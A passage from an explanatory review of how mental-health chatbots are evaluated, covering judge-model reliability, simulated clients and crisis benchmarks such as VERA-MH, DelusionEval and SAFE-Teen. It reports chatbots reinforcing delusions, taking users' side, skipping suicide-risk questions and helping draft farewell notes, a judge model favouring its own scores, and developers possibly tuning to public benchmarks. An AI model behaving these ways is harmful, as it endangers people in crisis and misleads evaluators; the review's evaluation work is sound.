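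The data are too limited to show that the judges outperformed the experts, and Chi and colleagues warn against concluding this. The 95% interval for the experts' agreement runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the agreement were 0.64, a single expert's correlation with the common view would be 0.80 and the judges' only 0.72, so the experts would be ahead. Chi and colleagues also chose replies with a wide range of endorsement, which tends to raise agreement.

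A fairer method compares each clinician with the majority of the other clinicians, and the judge with a majority of clinicians too. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) did this with six clinicians and 100 patient questions. The judge still had a small advantage, because it was compared with all six clinicians and each clinician with only the other five. Comparing the judge with the same groups of five would remove this advantage.

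The people who provide the reference ratings need to be able to recognise the behaviour. Chi and colleagues also had 94 members of the public rate the replies, and by majority vote they identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. A judge validated against ordinary users' ratings could therefore fail to detect a chatbot's habit of taking the user's side.

### Why agreement between judges is not validity

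Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with each other on endorsement (0.75) more than either agreed with the experts. Some of that extra agreement may come from shared mistakes, since language models are trained on much of the same text. Judges could all give a high score to a warm but dangerous reply, so agreement between them does not show that their scores are correct.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They made small edits to texts in four domains, some changing the meaning and others only the style, and human annotators decided which way the scores should move. The seven judges averaged 0.945 for stability when only the style changed, but their responsiveness to changes in meaning was only 0.319. They were better at detecting when a claim was made broader than when it was made more firmly. In a counselling reply, they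 might detect a change from "this helps with panic attacks" to "this helps with anxiety of every kind", but miss a change to "this will stop your panic attacks", which could harm someone if the technique then fails.

Shared mistakes also limit what a developer can gain from a jury, a group of judges that decides by majority vote. If three judges each miss 20% of faulty replies independently, the majority misses only

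$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

or about 10%. If they all miss the same replies, the majority still misses 20%. And if each judge independently misses 60%, the majority misses 65%, so the jury is worse than a single judge.

The judges in CounselBench did even worse at detecting toxic language. Seven of the nine caught none of the 111 toxic sentences, so a majority vote would have missed them all. Sending a reply to a clinician whenever any judge objects would have caught at most four of the 111, with more false alarms than a majority vote.

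## Testing whole conversations with simulated clients

In most tests, clinicians or judge models score counselling replies one at a time, but many counselling skills can only be seen over several exchanges. A counsellor has to draw out facts the client hasn't mentioned, sense when the client is ready for a painful subject, remember what the client said earlier, and notice when a remark has hurt them.

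A client might mention early on that her mother died in March, and fifteen messages later the chatbot might suggest ringing her mother for support. The suggestion might score well if judged on its own, but it is a bad mistake in this conversation. The next thing to test is whether the chatbot can repair it. Pombal adds in *Inside MindEval* that a whole session of soothing replies can teach someone to avoid whatever frightens them, even though a single one does no harm.

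To test a whole conversation, researchers have the model talk to a simulated client. Fixed transcripts like HealthBench's aren't enough, because the model writes only one reply.

### Setting up the conversations

The simulated client needs a profile. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) includes one for Dennis, a dental assistant who lives alone with a cat, wakes at three every morning and has severe symptoms of depression and anxiety. A four-paragraph backstory explains how he came to be in this state. Without backstories, the model playing the clients kept reusing a few generic life stories. The model being tested gets a short summary of Dennis but not the backstory or the rubric.

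The next step is to decide what the client will reveal and when. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) used simple rules to test intake interviews in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*. The client mentions self-harm only when asked directly and carefully, and plays down drug use the first time it comes up.

*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) makes disclosure depend on trust. The client's trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, and each exchange can move it up or down by 0.25 or 0.5. The client will talk about a memory only once trust reaches that memory's threshold. If a childhood rejection has a threshold of 3.5, the model playing the counsellor needs four gains of 0.25 to reach it, and one tactless remark can cancel two of them. A model that asks too early may get silence, a change of subject or an objection, and so learn less about the client.

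A standard MindEval conversation has 20 turns, counting both sides, and takes about 20 minutes when a person plays the client. A judge model then scores the transcript, using either a few broad ratings or dozens of narrow questions.

Finally, the tester has to choose between adding clients and repeating conversations with the same ones. If scores vary between clients with variance σ²_client, and between repeated conversations with the same client with variance σ²_run, the standard error of a model's average over n clients with m conversations each is

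$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{client}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{run}}{nm}}$$

If the variance is 0.3 between clients and 0.2 between conversations with the same client, and the budget covers 200 conversations, talking to 200 clients once each gives a standard error of 0.05, while talking to 50 clients four times each gives 0.08. Using more clients is therefore better for estimating the average, though repeated conversations are better for finding out how often the model fails a particular client. If it fails a client in one conversation out of five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time and ten runs will miss it 11% of the time.

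### MindEval

MindEval comes from Sword Health, which is developing its own language models for mental health. The published results cover twelve general-purpose models and none of Sword's. Each model talked to 50 clients played by Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the transcripts from 1 to 6 on five criteria. A score of 3 or 4 means the model was acceptable but had notable limitations.

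| Model | Average | Ethical and professional conduct | AI-specific communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.83 | 4.58 | 3.11 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.76 | 4.53 | 2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.68 | 4.35 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5 | 3.60 | 4.51 | 2.59 |
| Gemma3 12B | 3.43 | 4.18 | 2.77 |
| Gemma3 27B | 3.35 | 4.01 | 2.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.16 | 2.31 | 1.75 |

The last column covers habits such as stock phrases of validation, constant hedging and long explanations, and every model did worst on it. One psychologist complained that a model had offered four options to a client with severe depression and very little energy, who would probably have struggled to choose. The models date from 2025 and the leading ones have successors, so the ranking is of limited use.

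MindEval tested how realistic its simulated clients were by having ten psychologists play people from the client profiles in 25-minute chats. GPT-5 Chat then played the same people, and the researchers turned all the messages into vectors and measured the distances between them on a two-dimensional map. GPT-5 Chat's messages were closer to the psychologists' with the full MindEval prompt than with three simpler prompts. This is fairly weak evidence of realism, because the mapping method, t-SNE, preserves which points are neighbours much better than it preserves longer distances, and psychologists playing patients may not write as patients do.

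Four psychologists also rated 60 conversations to check the judge. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of conversations that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judge's τ with the average psychologist was 0.38, so ignoring ties, they ordered about 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Pombal and colleagues' description of the judge's correlations with the psychologists as strong seems generous. The judge agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another, but τ between psychologists ranged only from 0.12 to 0.39.

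The ranking of models was more stable than the individual scores. Of the 66 pairs of models, 57 kept their order when GPT-5 played the clients, and 60 did when it was the judge. But as the judge, GPT-5 raised its own rank by an average of 1.6 places.

Scores fell on every criterion when conversations grew from 20 turns to 40. They were also up to 5% lower with severely ill clients than with the whole set. The researchers conclude that the models get worse as conversations get longer, but the simulated clients may be partly responsible. Sabour and colleagues note that current simulators run out of things to say within 10 to 15 turns, and one that they tested ended up repeating thank-yous and goodbyes. Any counsellor would score poorly in the second half of such a session. Having people play the clients for 40 turns instead would show how much of the decline remains.

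Most models wrote more than ten sentences per turn by default and did better with shorter replies. Limiting replies to four sentences raised the average score, although the best model's score fell.

### CARE-Bench

Researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese speech and AI company iFLYTEK built *CARE-Bench* from over 1,500 published counselling cases. They selected 500 clients, from young children to people over 65, and balanced them across eight topics, including family, career and illness.

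Ten psychologists chatted with the simulated clients and wrote down what was unrealistic. Their comments became rules, an average of five per client. One prickly client, for example, must begin by stubbornly rejecting suggestions and only later show some helplessness. Before each message is sent, a model turns the rules into yes-or-no questions, checks the draft against those that apply, and rewrites it if it fails.

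Two psychology professionals then talked to 50 of the clients with and without these expert rules. The rules raised the authenticity rating from 5.85 to 6.25 out of 7. The lowest rating was for how much the client challenged the counsellor, which rose only from 3.83 to 4.08.

GPT-4o scored the sessions on the three therapy scales mentioned earlier, for alliance, empathy and counselling skill. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the six models on all three scales, though all six models are now old. The models' weakest skill was helping clients change, mainly because they seldom pointed out contradictions in what a client said. They also did worse with clients low in openness or agreeableness. The psychologists found that the models kept telling highly anxious or volatile clients to calm down.

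Two psychologists scored 100 of the sessions as a check. Their averages were close to GPT-4o's on all three scales (3.60 and 3.58 for alliance, for example). But averages can be similar even when scores for individual sessions differ, and the reported consistency of 0.72 is hard to judge without knowing how well the psychologists agreed with each other.

### K-Bench and its 89% agreement

*K-Bench* has 200 simulated clients, 160 of whom are at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or a combination of these. GPT-4o plays every client and scores the conversations, which last up to 20 turns. The September 2026 results cover 33 models, tested with different prompts and settings for a total of 125 configurations. The project's leaders were a psychologist at the University of Roehampton and the chief technology officer of Kivira Health, a British company that paid for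 the platform.

Six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated 151 transcripts, with at least three ratings for each. They gave the same answer in 89.4% of 22,816 comparisons between two clinicians on one item. This sounds like excellent agreement, but the figure doesn't allow for chance. How much that matters depends on how often the usual answer is "yes". If we treat every item as a yes-or-no question, 89.4% agreement could mean any of these:

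| Share of answers that are "yes" | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.79 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.41 |
| 94% | 89% | 0.06 |

Clinicians agreed on 98.2% of the clinical-judgement items. If 99% of the answers were "yes", two people answering at random at that rate would agree 98.0% of the time. The answers may have been mostly "yes", because the average model configuration scored 99.8 out of 100 on both clinical judgement and supportive conversation. The shares of "yes" and "no" answers for the 151 transcripts would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

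Agreement was lower on questions where answers probably varied more, at 82.1% on whether the model had explored the risk properly and 65.7% on how severe a suicide risk was. Even the 65.7% includes transcripts with no suicide risk, where "none" is presumably an easy answer. The large number of comparisons doesn't solve these problems, since they all come from the same six people and 151 transcripts.

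The judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, but this figure has the same weakness. It also covers all 151 transcripts, apparently including those the developers used to adjust the judge's prompt.

Overall scores ranged from 81.2 to 99.0, with GPT-5.5 first and the top two entries 0.01 points apart. Scores for exploring risk are much more informative. They averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1, so some models sounded supportive but failed to ask what they needed to know. Instructing models to be warm, emotionally supportive listeners lowered the combined score for judging and exploring risk in 37 of 61 matched comparisons.

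Taken alone, these results could suggest that supportive conversation is nearly solved, while MindEval's could suggest that no model is close. The models differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from the rubrics. MindEval reserves its top two scores for exceptional work, while most of the items here are scored "yes", "partly" or "no" according to whether the model did something.

The developers compared their simulated clients with 50 real users of Amanda, a mental-health chatbot, and found that the wording overlapped substantially. But the studies of Amanda had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covers only clients with no risk and doesn't show whether the other 160 simulated clients talk about suicide or violence as real people do.

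The developers keep the clients and the judge's prompt secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but this means outsiders can't check the conversations. MindEval's developers published everything.

### Are the clients like real people?

The psychologists who worked on MindEval found its simulated clients too easy to work with, because they shared information quickly and accepted suggestions straight away. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) measured something similar by comparing 64 practice chats in which a student played the client with 74 in which the client was played by Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now old model.

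When students played the client, 59% of their sentences described or clarified the problem, compared with 45% of Mixtral's. Mixtral talked about solutions more often (18% against 11%). The trainee counsellors also guided or structured the conversation less with Mixtral, in 12% of their sentences compared with 23% with the students. A chatbot under test might adapt in the same way, so an easy client could hide a weakness in leading a conversation. However, the students were only acting, and the two sets of chats took place on different platforms with partly different groups.

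Simulated clients are also too similar to one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares people with the same total on a symptom questionnaire. If X and X′ are the answers of two such people, the variation in a group is the expected total difference between them:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k} |X_k - X'_k|$$

Suppose two people both score 18 on the PHQ-9, but one rates the first six symptoms 3 and the last three 0, while the other rates the first three 0 and the last six 3. The differences between their answers to each item add up to 18 points. Two simulated clients who answer 2 to every item also score 18, but their answers are identical.

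Real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as those of simulated clients with the same PHQ-9 totals, across 17 models. At totals of 15 or more, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. The models seem to give each symptom the level typical of the illness, so their clients have nearly every symptom to some degree.

Acting a part can't fully explain this. In one of the human samples, researchers told uninjured students to fake an injury for a reduction in their fees. On a questionnaire about trauma symptoms, these students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. The highest ratio for any model was 0.37.

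If simulated clients have nearly every symptom, a test of diagnosis won't catch a model that never recognises when a symptom is absent. The stated severity can be unreliable too. Simulated clients told that they were mildly depressed had a median PHQ-9 total of 12, which is in the moderate range. The best remedy so far is to have the model playing the client put a real person's pattern of symptoms into words. This restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

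### Who should judge the client?

The *PatientAct* results suggest that a judge model is not a reliable way to check whether simulated clients are realistic. Sabour and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, compared their simulator with three others in 160 conversations, all with the same artificial therapist. People with a background in psychology rated 80 conversations from 1 to 5, and GPT-5.4 rated all 160. The researchers also tested a version of PatientAct that writes each message without first choosing the client's emotional reaction and behaviour.

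| Simulator | Pace of disclosure: people | Pace of disclosure: GPT-5.4 | Resistance: people | Resistance: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-ψ | 3.65 | 4.60 | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.50 | 4.05 | 3.08 | 2.92 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.05 | 3.33 | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| PatientAct | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.82 | 3.25 |
| PatientAct without the reaction step | 3.75 | 4.75 | 2.98 | 3.45 |

The people preferred PatientAct on these criteria and on the other three. GPT-5.4 judged Patient-ψ's pace of disclosure the most natural of the four simulators, although in one example Patient-ψ's client had revealed the main problem in her relationship by the fourth turn. GPT-5.4 also preferred the cut-down PatientAct to the full version on every criterion, and the people disagreed each time. A developer who relied on GPT-5.4 would have removed the part that made the clients more lifelike.

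GPT-5.4's ratings correlated with the human raters' at between 0.09 and 0.37. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 to 0.53), so no judge could have matched them very closely. It is also unknown whether more realistic clients would change which counselling model scores best. Running the same models against both PatientAct and an easier simulator would answer that.

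A realistic client also has to stay consistent with the facts in its profile. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some simulated clients respond well to the interviewer but pick up false facts. If the profile gives five months of low mood and the interviewer says "during these six months", the client may adopt six. Other clients keep to the facts but give nearly the same answer whether the interviewer is kind or pushy. The first failure is especially bad for a benchmark, because when the model being tested jumps to a conclusion, the client will confirm it.

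PsyInterviewee therefore keeps the facts about the client in a file that the conversation can't change. The conversation affects only how much the client reveals and how. In 25-turn interviews with 30 simulated clients, Qwen3.7-Plus rated PsyInterviewee 3.96 out of 5 for sticking to the facts, and rated the best of four alternatives 3.47. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated PsyInterviewee 3.11 and the best alternative 2.50.

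Both judges ranked PsyInterviewee first, but one of them, Qwen3.7-Plus, also played the clients, and no mental-health expert reviewed the scores. PsyInterviewee's lead in adapting to the interviewer came mostly from two measures based on the length of its replies. It did no better than the other systems at building on earlier parts of the conversation. Given PatientAct's findings, it would be unwise to accept these rankings without asking clinicians.

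### An intake interview that one score would misrepresent

Shi and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested GPT-4o as an interviewer for psychiatric intake, the first structured conversation with a new patient. The model is old, but the university's staff can use it through a secure system approved for health data. GPT-4o interviewed two simulated patients five times each. Six psychiatrists and psychologists each interviewed one patient for about 20 minutes, and GPT-4o sent as many messages as these clinicians sent on average.

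The main score came from ten background facts, such as whether the patient had a job, children or a history of treatment. The patients also had a safety concern for the interviewer to find.

| | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Facts true of the patient that the interviewer found | 7 of 18 (39%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Interviews that identified the safety concern | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Interviews that also established relevant detail about it | 2 of 6 | 3 of 10 |

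Averaging the first two rows would give GPT-4o 89% and the clinicians 44%, but they compare very differently in the transcripts. In one, GPT-4o asked about thoughts of self-harm, and the patient said they sometimes got tired of everything but weren't going to do anything. GPT-4o then asked about concentration. It changed the subject after a disclosure in seven of the ten interviews, and in six of those it didn't acknowledge what the patient had said. A clinician who got a similar answer spent six turns on it, asking about hopelessness, passive thoughts of death and finally access to means.

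The fact score also overstates GPT-4o's performance. Twenty minutes is short for an intake, which routinely takes over an hour at Johns Hopkins. A clinician may reasonably leave questions about tobacco for later when a patient sounds suicidal, but GPT-4o kept asking routine questions.

Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o obtained details about a third of the concerns it identified, while the clinicians did so for two thirds of theirs. But the clinicians identified fewer concerns, and across all the interviews the rates were 30% for GPT-4o and 33% for the clinicians. There were too few interviews for either comparison to show that the clinicians were safer. The simulated patients may also disclose suicidal thoughts differently from real patients, which the researchers have not yet tested.

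Even ten interviews are enough to show that GPT-4o tends to move on after a disclosure, and a hospital could fix this before any patient used the system. To find the problem, evaluators have to count how often the interviewer follows up a disclosure and report that number separately from the facts.

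## Testing how models respond to people in crisis

Ten interviews were enough to show that GPT-4o tends to change the subject, because it did so in most of them. The worst failures in a crisis are much rarer. If a chatbot encouraged suicide when talking to one suicidal user in a thousand, testers would probably not discover this in ten interviews, or even a hundred.

An average score can hide such a failure even when a test catches it. Suppose 99 conversations score 4.5 out of 5, and one scores 0 because the chatbot tells someone that their plan to die makes sense. The average is 4.46. A model that scored 4.4 every time would rank lower, even though it never made this mistake. Testers therefore need to count dangerous failures separately.

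### What a clean record proves

If a model fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, we set this to 5% and solve for p:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Conversations without a failure | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
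| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* notes that, according to OpenAI, roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation, even a 0.1% failure rate would affect 1,200 people a week.

The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, which simulated ones rarely are. For example, a test might have ten simulated users who each have ten conversations with the model. If the model always fails or always succeeds with a given user, the 100 conversations are no more informative than ten, and seeing no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

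Testers can find more failures for the same effort by choosing difficult users or steering the conversation towards a bad reply, but the resulting failure rate doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Nearly all the percentages below have this limitation, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how many people a model will harm.

### What a crisis test scores

Unlike PsyEval's multiple-choice crisis questions, a test conversation doesn't announce the crisis. Crisis tests score some or all of the following:

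- Noticing risk. People often hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them.
- Asking about it. The model should ask clearly whether the person is thinking about suicide and whether they are safe now.
- Guiding the person to human help, such as a crisis line, a professional or someone they trust.
- Not reinforcing delusions. If someone believes that strangers are sending them coded messages, a good reply takes their fear seriously without confirming the belief.
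- Not refusing coldly. "I can't discuss this" avoids saying anything dangerous, but it leaves the person alone with the problem.

Even psychiatrists disagree about how good a reply to a suicidal person is, so a model's score depends heavily on how narrowly the rubric defines each criterion.

### VERA-MH: the first version and its check against clinicians

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) comes from Spring Health, an American mental-health company. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version limited to suicide risk. Clinicians wrote ten personas (profiles for the simulated users) that varied in their level of risk and how open they were about it, and a judge model scored the conversations.

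The first judge was too lenient. When 15 clinicians rated an early set of conversations, the judge matched a clinician's rating only 41% of the time on how well the chatbot had asked about risk, and 60% of the time on how supportive it had been. Belli and colleagues also worried that the benchmark would soon be too easy, since the chatbots' scores were already close to the maximum. The judge's leniency may have contributed to those scores.

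The team revised the rubric and published a larger check in June 2026. Three different models each played all ten personas in conversations with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview), producing 90 conversations in total. Six licensed clinicians took part, and three of them independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it.

The rubric has five dimensions. On each one, raters can call the chatbot's behaviour "best practice", "suboptimal" (flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone) or "high potential for harm". A fourth option covers conversations with no sign of risk. The worst thing the chatbot does on a dimension determines the rating, so a kind remark can't make up for a dangerous one. Adding up the published reasons for the harm ratings gives these totals:

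| Dimension | "High potential for harm" (of 270 ratings) | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | 4 (1%) | Did not flag the risk |
| Confirms risk | 145 (54%) | Did not establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe |
| Guides to human care | 134 (50%) | Gave no specific crisis service open at all hours |
| Supportive conversation | 2 (1%) | Blamed or over-validated the user (one each) |
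| Follows AI boundaries | 37 (14%) | Diagnosed the user |

The chatbots almost always detected that something was wrong and responded supportively, but in about half the ratings they did not determine how much danger the person was in. A test of empathy alone would have missed this failure. All three chatbots have successors, so the percentages are probably out of date.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians. Between their majority rating and the judge, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, depending on which of four models was the judge. This is much better agreement than most studies of counselling replies have found, probably partly because the rubric's questions are specific.

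All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. The alpha also pools the five dimensions, which can raise it for the same reason that pooling can raise an ICC.

When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other, in 63 of 229 cases. This is likely to happen because the worst behaviour decides the rating. If one clinician thinks "Are you okay tonight?" is a clear question about safety and another doesn't, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale.

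For a developer choosing a judge to catch dangerous conversations, the number of harmful cases missed matters as well as alpha. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha with the clinicians' majority (0.82) but missed the most ratings that the majority considered potentially harmful, 24 of 106. GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and missed 16. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show that the judge with the highest overall agreement can differ from the one that detects harm best.

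The simulated users were a weaker part of the benchmark. Clinicians rated the users' communication as only somewhat realistic (a median of 3 out of 5) and noticed repetition. More seriously, the clinicians' ratings of how openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the persona's instructions in only 65 of 178 cases. A persona written to hint at suicidal thoughts may have disclosed them openly, which would make the hardest part of the test easier than intended.

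### The 2026 version of VERA-MH

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a version of *VERA-MH* with 100 personas: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The simulated users no longer thank the chatbot at length. They can leave when they stop getting anything useful from it, and many do, apparently out of frustration.

The judge now answers up to 35 short questions, mostly yes or no, instead of receiving the whole rubric at once. It starts with the most serious failure on each dimension. A "yes" to a question about a failure settles the rating, and the judge moves on to the next dimension. This makes it clear why a chatbot lost marks, but a developer learns of only one failure per dimension. If the chatbot gave no crisis line and ignored the person's reasons for not calling one, the developer may discover the second problem only after fixing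 the first.

Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations with each persona, which gives 60 conversations with high-risk users. Even with no failures in those 60, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, or higher if the two conversations with a persona tend to have the same result. The agreement figures above also come from the earlier version, so agreement needs to be measured again with the new personas.

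Running the benchmark on one model cost about $220 in May 2026, and the code is public. The published results are for general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but the developer of a small counselling model could afford to run the benchmark before every release.

Publishing everything also makes cheating easier. Each run produces new conversations with the same 100 personas, so a developer could train a model to do well with those personas. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article from April 2026, describes the same problem with fixed sets of prompts. A developer could also run VERA-MH several times and publish the best result. Belli and colleagues acknowledge both risks.

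### Transluce: 77 model variants

The widest comparison comes from Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, which published its evaluation on 31 August 2026. It tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The models held over 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania.

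OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic. Judge models then scored 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they guided people towards human support more often.

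This is a large improvement, but the rates range from 2% to 36%, so a developer can't assume that a recent model is safe for people with delusions. The judge's mistakes also become important at the low end, because if a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, a model that never reinforces a delusion will appear to do so 2% of the time.

The evidence on suicide is also limited by sample size. If Transluce divided the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650. Even with no failures in 650 conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.5%, and the limit is higher in practice because only some of the simulated users were suicidal.

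Many of the remaining problems arise when a user presents the situation as a practical task. Recent models will help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggest that users are writing about themselves. Models now rarely give practical help with preparing for death, but when they do, it tends to be with a task such as writing a farewell note. The model seems to treat the request as a writing job, so a test in which users only talk about their feelings would miss this weakness.

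Most evaluators test a model through its API, which developers use to build their own products. Consumers use an app, which may add instructions, filters and other safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. API tests are therefore a better guide to the apps than the added safeguards would suggest.

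That comparison doesn't cover the older models, because the apps no longer offer them. Transluce points out that these models may have behaved differently in the apps than in its tests, so the figures of 69% to 82% don't measure how often ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions in 2024 or 2025.

### Simulated users who push for a bad reply

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, published in Nature Medicine, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that builds up during a conversation. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or approval for a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting users talked to nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

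Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to draw out unsafe behaviour from the chatbot. Conversations lasted up to ten exchanges but ended early if Claude classed the chatbot's behaviour as a failure. Judge models scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

Users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, and users with obsessive-compulsive disorder received the least concerning. The same request could be fairly harmless from one user and dangerous from another, because support that helps most people can worsen a particular illness. Telling someone to trust their instincts may encourage a person with low self-esteem, but it is bad advice for someone in a manic episode who is about to spend their savings.

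Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. The stopping rule may account for part of this, since conversations that end when the chatbot fails tend to finish on a bad reply. An additional experiment gives better evidence that earlier replies influence later ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and a small difference (about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale) remained over five further exchanges.

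Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02 (lower is better), followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. But Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, so the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. They conclude that favouritism doesn't explain Claude's lead, but the check doesn't fully rule it out, because they compared the new score with the other chatbots' scores from the Claude-run test. Those scores might also have been higher or lower with GPT-5 in both roles. Testing all nine chatbots that way would settle the question.

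Twenty-seven clinicians also gave a total of 488 ratings of single exchanges. Ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41 between clinicians and 0.49 between a clinician and the judge. Agreement was lower than for VERA-MH, perhaps because the clinicians rated how concerning a reply was instead of answering narrow questions about it.

### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations rather than simulated users, whose behavior depends on how a language model portrays people in crisis. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, gave the researchers their transcripts.

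DelusionEval uses 589 excerpts from real conversations, typically about 20 messages long. At each of the user's messages, the tested model was given the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. A judge model then checked the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings. Each new test returned to the original transcript, so the tested model's replies never affected what the user said. DelusionEval therefore measures whether a model would continue a harmful conversation, but not whether better replies early on would have prevented it.

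When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, 50.3% of its replies fed delusions. GPT-5.4 did much better, at 15.6%. The rate among the original replies was 86.2%, but using that as the baseline would exaggerate the progress, because the researchers had chosen these stretches of conversation for their harmful replies. Not every recent model did better than GPT-4o, and 70.0% of the replies from one version of Grok 4.20 fed delusions.

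Avoiding harm and offering help turned out to be quite different. Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose model, fed delusions in only 12.8% of its replies, fewer than GPT-5.4. But on the measure of discouraging self-harm and violence it scored 5.0%, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A score based only on harmful statements would have put the two close together. (A perfect model might not score 100% on discouraging harm either, since it doesn't need to repeat the point in every reply.)

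The most useful finding for test designers is that models responded worse when the conversation was longer. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Most simulated conversations in this field have 20 or 30 messages, so tests that use them may underestimate the risk to people who talk to a chatbot for weeks. The researchers could not reliably remove identifying details from the longer transcripts and did not release them, so others can't easily repeat this part of the study.

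Eighteen people are also a small and unusual group. A study in JMIR Mental Health (corresponding author Arnaiz-Rodriguez) provides a larger collection of real messages, drawn from 12 public datasets and sorted into six categories of crisis. ELLIS Alicante's *Mental Health Crisis Benchmark and Response Evaluation Datasets* lists 2,252 examples, along with models' replies, human ratings and a judge model's verdicts on whether the replies were appropriate.

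The six categories broaden the test by including violent thoughts as well as suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Assessing whether a model recognizes a crisis separately from how well it replies also helps a developer find the cause of a failure. If a model labels a message correctly but replies badly, teaching it more warning signs won't help. Individual messages can't show how a model handles a crisis that emerges gradually, though, so this kind of test complements the longer tests.

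### Teenagers, and what happens when they push back

Neither version of the VERA-MH rubric has been checked with teenage users, and the first set of personas included no teenagers. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the evaluation, which has 106 scenarios and 22 safety criteria.

Its main innovation is to copy a conversation and change one thing the teenager does. Suppose a boy asks a chatbot how to change the dose of his medication, and the chatbot declines and suggests asking his doctor. In one copy he agrees, and in another he says nobody else will listen and asks again. Everything before that point is identical, so any later difference in safety must come from the boy's response or from random variation in the models' replies.

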